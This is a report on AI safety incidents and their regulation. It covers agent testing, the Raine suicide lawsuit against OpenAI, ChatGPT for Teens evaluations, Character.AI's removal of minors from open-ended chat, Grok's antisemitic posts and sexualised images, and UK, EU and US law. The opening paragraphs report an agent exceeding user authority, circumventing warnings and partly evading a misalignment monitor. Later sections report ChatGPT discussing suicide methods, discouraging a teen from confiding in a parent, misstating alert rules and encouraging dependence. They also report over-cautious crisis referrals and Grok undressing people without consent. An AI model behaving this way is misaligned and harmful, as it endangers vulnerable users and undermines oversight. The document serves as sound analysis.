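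The agent exceeded its authority more often in longer sequences of work. OpenAI found moderate breaches in 8.6% of samples with five other tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. None was severe, and typical breaches were carrying information from one job into an unrelated one or editing a shared document. In a separate test, GPT-6 Astra kept trying to get around a warning in about 15% to 17% of runs. OpenAI designed many of these tests to be difficult, so the rates do not describe ordinary use, but a product that runs all day will perform many tasks.

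Even a moderate fault would leave a lot to clean up. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million agents each take 20 actions a day and a bad update makes one action in 10,000 exceed what the user authorised. If the fault lasts five days, as in April 2025, that makes 10,000 such actions. After the rollback, someone still has to find them in the records, work out which can be reversed and tell the people affected, some of whom may never have used the product. OpenAI monitors Dots for misaligned behaviour, and its system can page the security team about the most serious cases. When tested on whether it could evade this system, the model had some success in avoiding the priority level that triggers a page.

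## Detecting users at risk of suicide: ChatGPT and Character.AI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. OpenAI's classifiers had flagged hundreds of his ChatGPT messages for self-harm, but his parents allege that this triggered nothing comparable to OpenAI's monitoring of Dots, which can page the company's security team.

Their lawsuit concerns the step between detecting a danger and acting on it. OpenAI has since tried to improve ChatGPT's answers and to alert parents. Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, instead chose to stop offering open-ended chat to minors.

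### What the Raine family alleges

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025. Their allegations appear most fully in the *First Amended Complaint*, which their law firm, Edelson PC, prepared that October. No court has endorsed the account that follows.

Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mainly for schoolwork, and first mentioned suicide to it that December. OpenAI's software scored each message and image for the probability that it involved self-harm. It flagged 377 messages, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT had also stored Adam's age, 16.

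The parents say that ChatGPT sometimes suggested sources of help but kept discussing suicide methods, and that it discouraged Adam from confiding in his mother. OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation. Hours before his death, Adam uploaded a photograph of his preparations, and the systems rated its self-harm risk at 0%.

If this is accurate, the classifier missed the most urgent item, and OpenAI did not act on the many items it had caught. Better detection would have helped only with the first problem. Even a rule that ignored every score below 90% would have flagged 23 messages from one child's account, and the weekly totals were rising.

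What OpenAI knew at the time is less certain. The lawyers present the scores as the company's own real-time records, but they attribute the 0% score to the Moderation API, a tool that outside developers can also run. The court will have to determine which scores OpenAI had while Adam was alive and whether any employee could see them.

The family argues that OpenAI could have intervened, because ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text. Recognising a request for a whole book is much easier than deciding when to end a conversation with someone in distress, and ending it might leave that person with nobody to talk to. But ChatGPT could have refused to give any information about suicide methods while continuing the conversation, or OpenAI could have passed the account to a trained reviewer.

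The family also blames OpenAI's written rules. It alleges that until May 2024 these required ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm, and that OpenAI then told the model to let users feel heard and not to end the conversation. In February 2025 the company allegedly removed suicide from its list of prohibited content and told the model to take extra care instead. The plaintiffs' *News Alert* (2025) describes how their legal theory changed as a result, from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. The change in wording does not prove the family's claim that OpenAI wanted to keep users engaged, because there are legitimate reasons to replace a flat refusal with a sympathetic answer.

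The complaint also cites OpenAI's own test results. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on instructions for self-harm when testers asked single questions. When OpenAI later tested it in conversations with several turns, the score fell to 73.5%.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI answered the lawsuit on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said the chatbot had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had described having recurring suicidal thoughts years before he used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that OpenAI also said Adam had told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life.

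The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that OpenAI also argued Adam had broken its terms of use and disguised his intentions to get around the safeguards. OpenAI accused the family of quoting his chats selectively and gave the court the full transcripts under seal. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing" and objected to OpenAI blaming Adam for how he used ChatGPT, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*.

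The earlier risk factors bear on causation, which is probably the hardest part of the family's case. The hundred referrals are more ambiguous because they show that ChatGPT often gave the recommended answer, but also suggest that it detected the danger about a hundred times, so it is harder to explain why nothing else happened. The terms-of-use argument seems weak on product safety grounds, because a company should expect a suicidal teenager to ignore a ban on discussing suicide.

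In January 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy ordered the coordination of 13 cases, including the Raines' (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists them under the title ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. Coordination lets one San Francisco court handle the evidence-gathering and legal questions the cases share. By 1 December 2026 there were 33 coordinated lawsuits (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). The families did not yet know whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). Eight state attorneys general also sued the company in October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

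OpenAI changed the product long before any ruling. A week after the Raines sued, it said it had begun to send some conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models. These models work through a problem before answering, and OpenAI says they follow safety guidelines more consistently. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that this was part of a 120-day plan. Parental controls followed later in September. OpenAI may have been working on these measures already, but they reached the public about five months after Adam's death.

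### How many users are in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of three problems in a given week. The figures in the table come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), except for the head counts, which assume 800 million weekly users. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* gives the same counts for the first two rows.

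| Sign | Share of weekly users | People | Claimed fall in poor answers in real use | Acceptable answers in hard tests, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 65% | 77%, then 91% |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 65% | 27%, then 92% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | About 80% | 50%, then 97% |

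Some people fall into more than one group, so the rows do not add up to a total. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026. If the share with signs of suicidal planning has stayed the same, that group would now be 1.5 million people a week.

To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each problem looks like in a conversation and what a good answer would be. Outside clinicians reviewed the guides, and OpenAI applied them to real conversations. It warned that small differences in method could change the results greatly. If the true rate were 0.15%, a tool that wrongly counted one in 1,000 other users would raise the estimate to about 0.25%. The suicide figure covers only explicit signs, so it leaves out people who hide their intentions or hint at them.

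OpenAI measured the improvement by comparing a new version of GPT-5 with the one released in August 2025. It checked the improvement in real traffic, in automated tests with more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each problem, and through clinicians. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o and found 52% fewer undesirable answers about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI had admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and it reported more than 95% reliability in a new set of them.

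The answers likely improved, since all three methods showed improvement. The size of the improvement is harder to judge. OpenAI reported that the rate of poor answers in real use fell by 65% but did not publish the rate itself, so the number of remaining failures is unknown. The company also graded the model against its own definition of a good answer, which it had trained the model to meet. Clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable, so some of the remaining errors are matters of opinion.

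### Why most alarms would be false

Improving the model's answers only requires it to respond well to each message. Before alerting another person, however, the company must decide which users are really in danger, which is difficult because such users are rare.

Suppose that 0.15% of 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, are at risk. Suppose also that a classifier has 90% *sensitivity*, meaning it flags 90% of those at risk, and 99% *specificity*, meaning it leaves 99% of everyone else unflagged. These accuracy figures are invented. The classifier finds 1.08 million of the people at risk and misses 120,000. It also flags 1% of the other 798.8 million users, or about 8 million people, so only about 12% of the people it flags are at risk.

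In general, if *p* is the share of users at risk, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, then

share of flags that are right = (*p* × *s*) / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*))

Because *p* is so small, the result depends mostly on the specificity. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in a footnote to its estimates, comparing it to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. The second and third rows below, which also use invented figures, show how stricter thresholds might change the result.

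| Setting | People at risk found | People at risk missed | People wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 1,080,000 | 120,000 | 7,988,000 | 12% |
| 60% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity | 720,000 | 480,000 | 799,000 | 47% |
| 30% sensitivity, 99.99% specificity | 360,000 | 840,000 | 80,000 | 82% |

The best setting depends on what happens after a flag. If ChatGPT only adds a crisis line's number to its answer, a false alarm irritates the user briefly, and the setting in the first row is acceptable. People may learn to skip these messages if they see too many, but each one does little harm.

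Human review is much more expensive. At five minutes per flagged person, the first setting would take about 756,000 hours a week, or nearly 19,000 full-time reviewers. The strictest setting would need around 900 reviewers, which a large company could afford, but it would miss 70% of the people at risk. Reviewers also make mistakes, and five minutes is not long to judge a stranger's state of mind from text.

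At the first setting, about seven of every eight alerts sent to parents would be wrong. A false alert could start a useful conversation at home, or it could cause an argument and lead the teenager never to write about such feelings again. Parents who receive several false alerts may ignore the next one.

Calls to the police need the strictest standard. Police could not make eight million mistaken visits a week, and even 80,000 would put many frightened people in front of armed officers. A visit can also end badly when the flag was right. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. The next month Altman wrote that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the parents, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent.

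Companies can improve these numbers by checking flags in stages. If a second classifier with the same accuracy re-examined every flag in the first row, and its errors were independent of the first classifier's, about 92% of the remaining flags would be right and the two together would still find 972,000 people. In practice, the errors would not be independent, because a novelist's draft about a suicidal character could fool both classifiers. Looking at a whole account over time is more promising, because a rising weekly count of dark messages is stronger evidence of risk than one message, which means little by itself. The allegations about Adam Raine's account are especially damaging, if true, because the account would have shown a pattern over time, not a single doubtful flag.

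### The privacy objection

People tell ChatGPT things they have told nobody else, partly because no person is listening. If they learn that a reviewer might read their messages, or that a parent or police officer might hear about them, some will stop writing honestly. Those people may lose a source of support and become harder to help. The objection is stronger because few users are at risk, so most of the people whose private conversations a reviewer read would not be.

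For some teenagers, an alert to a parent is itself dangerous. In 2026, testers invented characters to try out ChatGPT's parental alerts. One was a 14-year-old girl who wrote that her abusive father would hurt her if ChatGPT contacted him. A system that alerts whichever parent has linked an account cannot easily handle such a case.

Defenders of monitoring can reply that OpenAI's software already processes every message to answer it, so an automated check for danger adds little intrusion as long as no person reads the result. Much of the benefit also comes from better answers inside the chat, which expose nothing to anyone. Society already accepts limits to confidentiality when a life is at stake. For example, therapists may break confidentiality to prevent a patient's death.

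The comparison with therapists is limited because a therapist knows the patient, has training and usually explains the limits of confidentiality at the first session, while a classifier only estimates the probability that a stranger is at risk. The replies are therefore a much better justification for automated checks and supportive answers than for routine human review or police visits.

A company could also reveal less when it sends an alert. OpenAI's alerts to parents name the general subject, such as suicide or disordered eating, but don't include the conversation. Adults could choose their own trusted contact in advance, an option OpenAI was planning in September 2025. At the very least, users need to know the rules for alerts. During the 2026 test, ChatGPT said on a 16-year-old's account that it would not contact the parents, even though parental notifications were on. A teenager who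 later discovered that this was false would have good reason to feel deceived.

### Testing ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of prompts, classifiers and settings that ChatGPT turns on for users known or suspected to be between 13 and 17. It adds to the 2025 parental controls. OpenAI promised alerts about eating disorders, less friend-like conversation and more help with learning.

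The advocacy group Common Sense Media had just tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts, so it repeated the tests after the launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half from before the launch and half from after. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a professional or a general medical service. This strengthens the study because the testers could not adjust the standard to suit the answers.

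The comparison has limits. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen mode may not have caused every difference. All the accounts were in the San Francisco area, and the testers did not measure how consistently they scored the answers. Common Sense receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies it evaluates, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), but still gave ChatGPT its worst rating, "unacceptable risk".

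**Parental alerts.** Testers linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parent accounts and played four characters in crisis for five minutes to an hour. They wrote openly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, but no parent received an alert within OpenAI's target of one hour. In the longer tests, which lasted weeks, parents received four alerts. The two before the launch arrived three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. The two after the launch arrived within an hour, but neither gave the time of the conversation.

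**Crisis referrals.** ChatGPT's answers to the 201 prompts changed as follows.

| The answer included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77% to 74% is about six prompts and could be chance. Hotline referrals fell further, from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm. ChatGPT also asked fewer questions that might reveal how urgent the danger was, such as whether the teenager had already taken something. However, reviewers found much of the content clinically sound, and ChatGPT generally did not provide methods of self-harm. It missed cases elsewhere but was over-cautious about attention deficit disorder, offering a crisis resource in 27 of 30 conversations that did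 not call for one.

Under OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT should not suggest to minors that it has feelings or encourage emotional dependence. ChatGPT refused romantic and sexual role play, but its replies to 168 prompts about friendship and everyday life were mostly the same as before the launch. When a tester mentioned that friends were worried about how much the tester talked to ChatGPT, it answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

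**Study mode.** Parents can set hours in which new chats begin in a tutoring mode. A teenager can easily leave this mode by deleting "@study" from a message. In the test, ChatGPT then completed every assignment. This does far less harm than a missed crisis, but it means parents can't rely on the control.

**Age prediction.** Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, then wrote like young teenagers in about 1,000 prompts over seven days. ChatGPT never switched the accounts to teen mode, even when testers said they were 13 and its answers acknowledged this. A longer trial might have gone differently, because OpenAI also uses signals such as how long an account has existed. But a system that cannot act when users state their age will probably miss many children who lie about it only at registration.

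OpenAI replied that the findings were inaccurate because most of the testing might have ended before the parental controls were active. *ChatGPT for Teens' Safety Guardrails Fail to Flag Crises or Limit Engagement* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Eric Porterfield, said linking takes several hours. OpenAI had told Common Sense that alerts begin about three hours after linking, but only after seeing the draft did it add this to its help page. Common Sense checked and found that some but not all of the accounts had passed the three-hour mark.

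OpenAI's reply considerably weakens the first finding. Common Sense did not publish how many accounts had been linked for long enough, and its theory that alerts depend on weeks of history rests on only a few accounts. But accounts linked for longer than the three hours also produced no alerts. Parents could not have learned about the delay from the help page, so a parent who linked an account because a child seemed desperate that evening might have relied on an alert that could not arrive. The reply also does not explain the other four failures, which do not depend on linking.

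OpenAI announced eating-disorder alerts on 18 August but did not start them until 10 September, and it did not tell parents when they began. Common Sense asked OpenAI to publish what triggers an alert and how long one should take to arrive, and to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests showed that the protections worked. Keeping teenagers off ChatGPT would deprive many of them of a useful tool, but publishing the alert details would take OpenAI very little effort and would let parents judge how much to rely on the alerts.

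### Character.AI's removal of minors from open-ended chat

Character.AI has taken more drastic steps. Its users talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, so emotional attachment is a large part of the appeal. In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship that led to his suicide, according to KPUG's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*.

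Character.AI argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered its chatbots' output. The judge rejected that argument early in the case and let most of the claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The opposite ruling could have ended many other families' cases before anyone examined the evidence. The judge did not decide whether the chatbot had caused Sewell's death.

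In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and others brought by families in Texas, Colorado and New York. A settlement can compensate a family years sooner than a trial, but it leaves the allegations undecided. The companies did not disclose the terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the settlements required any change to the product.

Character.AI made its main change before the settlements. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then it limited their chat to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit gradually. Teenagers could still use characters to create content such as stories and videos. The phase-out was sensible because some of these users had become attached to the chatbots and might have reacted badly to losing them suddenly.

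The repair took about 13 months, measured from Garcia's lawsuit. Its major advantage over OpenAI's approach is that it does not depend on finding the few teenagers in danger. But every teenager loses open-ended chat, including those who used it harmlessly to practise a language or invent a fantasy world.

Character.AI still has to identify which users are teenagers. It said it would estimate users' ages with its own model and outside verification tools. A child who registered as an adult would keep full access if the model failed to identify them as a minor. Common Sense's experience with the 19-year-old accounts suggests this could happen, although it involved a different company's system.

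The announcement is therefore good evidence of what Character.AI committed to doing, but it doesn't reliably show what teenagers can still access. To find out whether the removal has held, testers would have to register adult accounts, behave like 13-year-olds for several weeks and record how many accounts lose open-ended chat. They would also need to check whether the story features still open to minors allow much the same conversations.

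## Grok's failures and the pressure to fix them

In late December 2025, users began using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, to digitally undress people in photographs. While Character.AI took open-ended chat away from all minors at once, xAI restricted one part of its service at a time, and testers kept finding other parts that still produced the pictures.

Grok has its own website and app, but people can also use it on Musk's social network X, where it answers publicly when a user tags it in a post. This makes its failures easy to notice and also spreads them. Grok had already had a public failure six months earlier, which xAI ended within a day.

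### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X and posted antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames. xAI apologised on X on 12 July and said that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had reactivated outdated instructions, which were separate from the language model. The instructions told Grok to be blunt, not to worry about offending people, to match the tone of the post it was answering and to keep its replies engaging. According to xAI, this led Grok to echo users' extremist views when it should have rejected them.

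xAI switched off Grok's replies on X at about 3:13 p.m. the next day, so the fault was live for about 16 hours. The company deleted posts, removed the old instructions, restructured the system and published the new system prompt. OpenAI's rollback of its flattering ChatGPT update alone took longer than that.

The explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. A few days earlier, xAI had also added a line to Grok's public system prompt telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted that line on 8 July. Outsiders cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

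xAI's failure to catch the update before release is harder to explain. In May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised prompt change and promised stricter review of prompt changes and a 24-hour monitoring team. Less than two months later, the faulty update still reached the public and stayed live for most of a day.

### How many sexualised images Grok produced

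xAI had added an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content in the summer of 2025, as Desmarais (2026) recounts in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*. In late December, X users began asking Grok in large numbers to alter photographs of real people, mostly women and sometimes children, to show them in revealing clothing or sexual poses.

Two non-profits, AI Forensics and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), measured the scale of Grok's failures. The New York Times and an analyst whose figures Bloomberg published also measured it. Their results appear in Computer Weekly, LexisNexis (2026), The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* and *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

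| Who measured | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | Collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, and about 20,000 of its images | 53% of images showed people in "minimal attire", 81% of them women |
| Analyst cited by Bloomberg | 24 hours | Counted images from Grok's account | Up to 6,700 sexualised images an hour |
| The New York Times | 9 days | Used AI models to classify a sample of 4.4 million images, with some checks by hand | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women |
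| CCDH | 11 days | Classified a random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million images, with the help of AI | About 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children |

The results agree fairly well. The Times' total averages about 8,300 images an hour, and CCDH's figure is higher partly because it includes men and children.

These figures don't measure how many images were made without consent. CCDH counted swimwear and underwear as sexualised and did not check the original photographs or users' requests, so some images may show people who altered their own photos or people who do not exist. Even if only a tenth of its 3 million images showed real people who had not agreed, that would be about 27,000 a day.

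The figure for children is based on about 101 images, or 0.5% of the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The evidence doesn't support "at least", because the estimate could be too high and not every image that CCDH called sexualised necessarily meets the legal definition of abuse material.

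### Why xAI's own rules did not prevent it

xAI's acceptable use policy already prohibited users from depicting real people in a pornographic manner and from sexualising children. Unlike Meta, then, the company had a written rule against at least the worst of these images, but it had built a product that often ignored it. A picture of someone in a bikini may also fall short of "pornographic", so the rule had a gap where many of the requests fell.

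The company's main safety document, its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, was of little help. It concentrates on catastrophes from malicious use, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, and from loss of control over an AI system. It sets numerical limits on how often a model may answer certain dangerous questions and how often it may lie in a test, but none for hate speech or sexualised images of real people, so Grok could have met every numerical limit during both failures.

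xAI also had few people to enforce its rules. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that two or three people made up Grok's safety team for most of 2025. Gold (2026), in *After ‘digital undressing’ criticism, Elon Musk’s Grok limits some image generation*, adds that three important members of xAI's safety staff left in the weeks before the scandal, and that Musk had complained in a meeting about the image tool's guardrails. If these reports are accurate, the company was weakening its safeguards while making the tool easier to misuse.

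Grok posted many of the images in public under its own name, which made them easy to detect. But many victims said they had reported images to X, received no answer and found the images still online, according to Fortune (2026).

### A repair in stages

X's first step, on 8 or 9 January 2026, was to limit some image requests to paying users. Gold found that the limit applied only when someone tagged Grok in a public post. Any X user could still press an "edit image" button, and Grok's own website and app still made pictures for free. Requiring payment may discourage some abusers and makes others easier to identify, but it does not stop those who pay. A spokesperson for the British prime minister objected that X had made creating unlawful images a "premium service".

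X's safety team announced the second and third steps together on 14 January. It said it had stopped all users, including subscribers, from using the Grok account to edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also said it would *geoblock* the generation of such images (block it by location) in countries where it was illegal. The wording DW quotes covers the Grok account and "Grok in X" but does not mention the separate website or app.

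Tests soon showed that this distinction mattered. A reporter for The Verge uploaded pictures of himself, and Grok undressed him on the app, the website and its chat page on X, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. The website did not require an account. On 19 January AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. This is weaker evidence of a failed repair, because xAI had chosen to offer adult content about invented people. The next day Desmarais's outlet, Euronews, asked Grok for a sexual image, and Grok refused.

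The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* describes the most useful test, which Reuters ran. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain submitted clothed photos of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) between 14 and 16 January, and with 29 of 43 (67%) on 27 and 28 January. A drop that large could arise by chance about one time in ten, even if the requests were independent. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests every time, so other developers had already found a way to prevent this.

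The reporters also noticed that Grok's public account was no longer producing the earlier flood of images. This was an improvement, because a picture that stays in a private chat does less damage than one posted under the victim's photo. But the person who requested it can still send it to colleagues or classmates.

Blocking by country was also weak because X did not name the countries. In Britain, sharing an intimate image without consent was already an offence, but making or requesting one became illegal only on 6 February. Before then, X could have argued that its promise did not apply to British users who only generated such images. A block in a country with a strict law also does little to protect a woman there if a stranger elsewhere can alter her photo.

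X made its first change about 15 days after 25 December, when AI Forensics' sample began, and announced the others after about 20 days. After 34 days, Grok still fulfilled two-thirds of Reuters' requests. In July, xAI had switched off Grok's replies entirely while it looked for the cause of an earlier failure. It could have done the same with image editing, though this would have inconvenienced people who used it harmlessly.

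Stopping new images also leaves the old ones in circulation. CCDH found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still publicly accessible on X on 15 January.

### What the UK Online Safety Act covers

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act requires social networks to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering it, and remove it swiftly once they know about it. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later.

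The Act covers chatbots only if they have certain features. Ofcom (2026) explains that a chatbot falls outside it if users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search several websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. Even when a chatbot is covered, the Act may not apply to everything it produces. An image that Grok posts on X counts as content that users share, so X has duties to deal with it. If Grok's separate app makes the same image in a private chat, Ofcom can generally act only if the image is pornographic, and then the duty is to keep children from seeing it. Ofcom therefore could not investigate whether the separate app created illegal images, although it was one of the places where testers still obtained sexualised pictures.

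Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make payment firms, advertisers or internet providers cut off a service. Neither power works quickly. Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's head of online safety, wrote in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, that even an interim court order needs nearly as much evidence as a full one. The regulator must also show that a breach is continuing, which gives a company a reason to make some changes before the case reaches court. Griffiths suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom order urgent temporary measures itself. This power would have been useful in January 2026, but it would need limits, because a regulator that can restrict a social network before proving a breach can also restrict lawful speech.

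Ofcom continued to collect evidence, announcing an audit of Grok on X for February and March using accounts and devices it controlled (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). By 14 October, Ofcom had narrowed the case to illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Nine months after opening the case, it had issued neither a provisional finding nor a fine. In May, X made commitments to Ofcom on illegal hate and terror content, including providing quarterly performance data for a year (Ofcom, 2026). These commitments are separate from the Grok investigation, as Figueiredo (2026) reports in *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says*.

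### What the EU Digital Services Act covers

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms, including X, to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to people's well-being. They must also send the European Commission a separate risk assessment before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. On 26 January, the Commission began investigating whether X had met these duties when it added Grok's functions, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

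Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published assessed Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on its platform as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. That seems right for the version that replies to posts on X, since users see its pictures in the same feed as other posts. The argument is less obvious for the separate app. If a platform can decide for itself that a built-in chatbot is outside its assessment, it can largely avoid the duty to look for risks before release.

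The Commission has an advantage over Ofcom in urgent cases because the DSA lets it order interim measures itself. Otherwise, it issues preliminary findings, the company replies, and the Commission makes a final decision, which can include a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide turnover. The Commission had still not decided the Grok case on 3 December 2026, the day after a separate ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect under the EU AI Act.

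The Commission already fined X €120 million under the DSA in late 2025 for other breaches, including misleading blue checkmarks. In July 2026, it accepted X's proposals for correcting those breaches, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). X is still contesting the fine in court with US government support, as Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. X and the US government could well resist a final decision on Grok in the same way.

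### National blocks and US states

Indonesia and Malaysia acted faster than either regulator. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January, both under communications rules that allow restrictions on services carrying prohibited content. Malaysia's regulator had already sent two notices and said that X's replies relied mainly on users reporting harmful images. The Philippines blocked Grok a few days later. All three countries restored access by early February, though Indonesia attached conditions.

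Authorities can block a chatbot without spending months gathering evidence, and the company loses users immediately. But a block also takes the whole chatbot away from people who never misused it. The authorities gave up much of their leverage when they lifted the blocks based on X's promises, while Reuters' reporters could still obtain the images elsewhere.

In the United States, California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January and two days later sent a cease-and-desist letter demanding that X and xAI stop producing nonconsensual explicit images. Only a court could have enforced that demand. Thirty-five state attorneys general also wrote to xAI to ask how it would prevent such images. Many of the pictures may fall outside the federal Take It Down Act, which deals with nudity and explicit sexual acts. Reuters did not request either. Private lawsuits allege that xAI left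 out standard safeguards and trained Grok on child abuse material.

### Did outside pressure produce the fixes?

| Date in 2026 | Outside action | Change by X |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | India gives X 72 hours to report on its measures | |
| 5 January | Ofcom contacts X and sets a deadline of 9 January | |
| 8 January | The European Commission orders X to keep documents about Grok | |
| 8–9 January | | Some image requests limited to paying users |
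| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok | |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens its investigation | |
| 14 January | California announces its investigation | Hours later, the editing limit and country blocks |
| 16 January | California sends its cease-and-desist letter | |
| 26 January | The Commission opens its investigation | |

Judging by the dates, X seems to have given way to pressure. It made its first change around Ofcom's deadline, which Mann (2026) reports in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*. Storyboard18 noted that X announced its second "just hours after" California acted. The dates at least rule out the Commission's formal investigation as a cause of either change, because it began after both.

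But the dates are weaker evidence than they appear. Outside bodies acted on eight of the 15 days from 2 to 16 January, so a change on a randomly chosen day would have had a 13 in 15 chance of falling on the day of such an action or the day after. Engineers also probably needed more than a few hours to build and test the editing limit, so they may have started before California's announcement. Meanwhile, US senators were asking Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, and that threat could have worried X more than a distant fine.

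The content of the changes is better evidence of X's motives than their timing. X blocked the generation of these images only where it was illegal, although the harm to the person pictured is the same everywhere. It also dealt first with Grok's public posts, which were attracting the most criticism. Both choices are what we would expect if X was responding to legal and public pressure, though it may have started with public posts because they spread furthest. X had a reason to resist stronger measures, since its leaders were boasting at the time of some of the highest engagement in its history.

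A smaller repair on X is more clearly linked to pressure. While investigating X over reports about Grok, Ofcom found an unrelated fault that let some accounts see pornographic posts without proving their age. Ofcom says the company fixed this immediately "in response to us raising these concerns". Ofcom had the power to impose a fine, but it then set aside its inquiry into X's duties to children without making any findings.

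## US requirements for chatbots: California's laws, the attorneys general and the FTC

Ofcom and the European Commission had to regulate Grok under laws written mainly for social networks. California has passed two laws specifically for chatbots, SB 243 in 2025 and SB 1119 in 2026. State attorneys general and the FTC have mostly relied on older laws against misleading or unfair treatment of consumers.

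Both California laws cover *companion chatbots*, which give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) point out that the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not on what its maker designed it for, so the laws probably cover some general-purpose chatbots too. The laws exclude customer service bots, some video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants.

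### SB 243: crisis referrals and a yearly count

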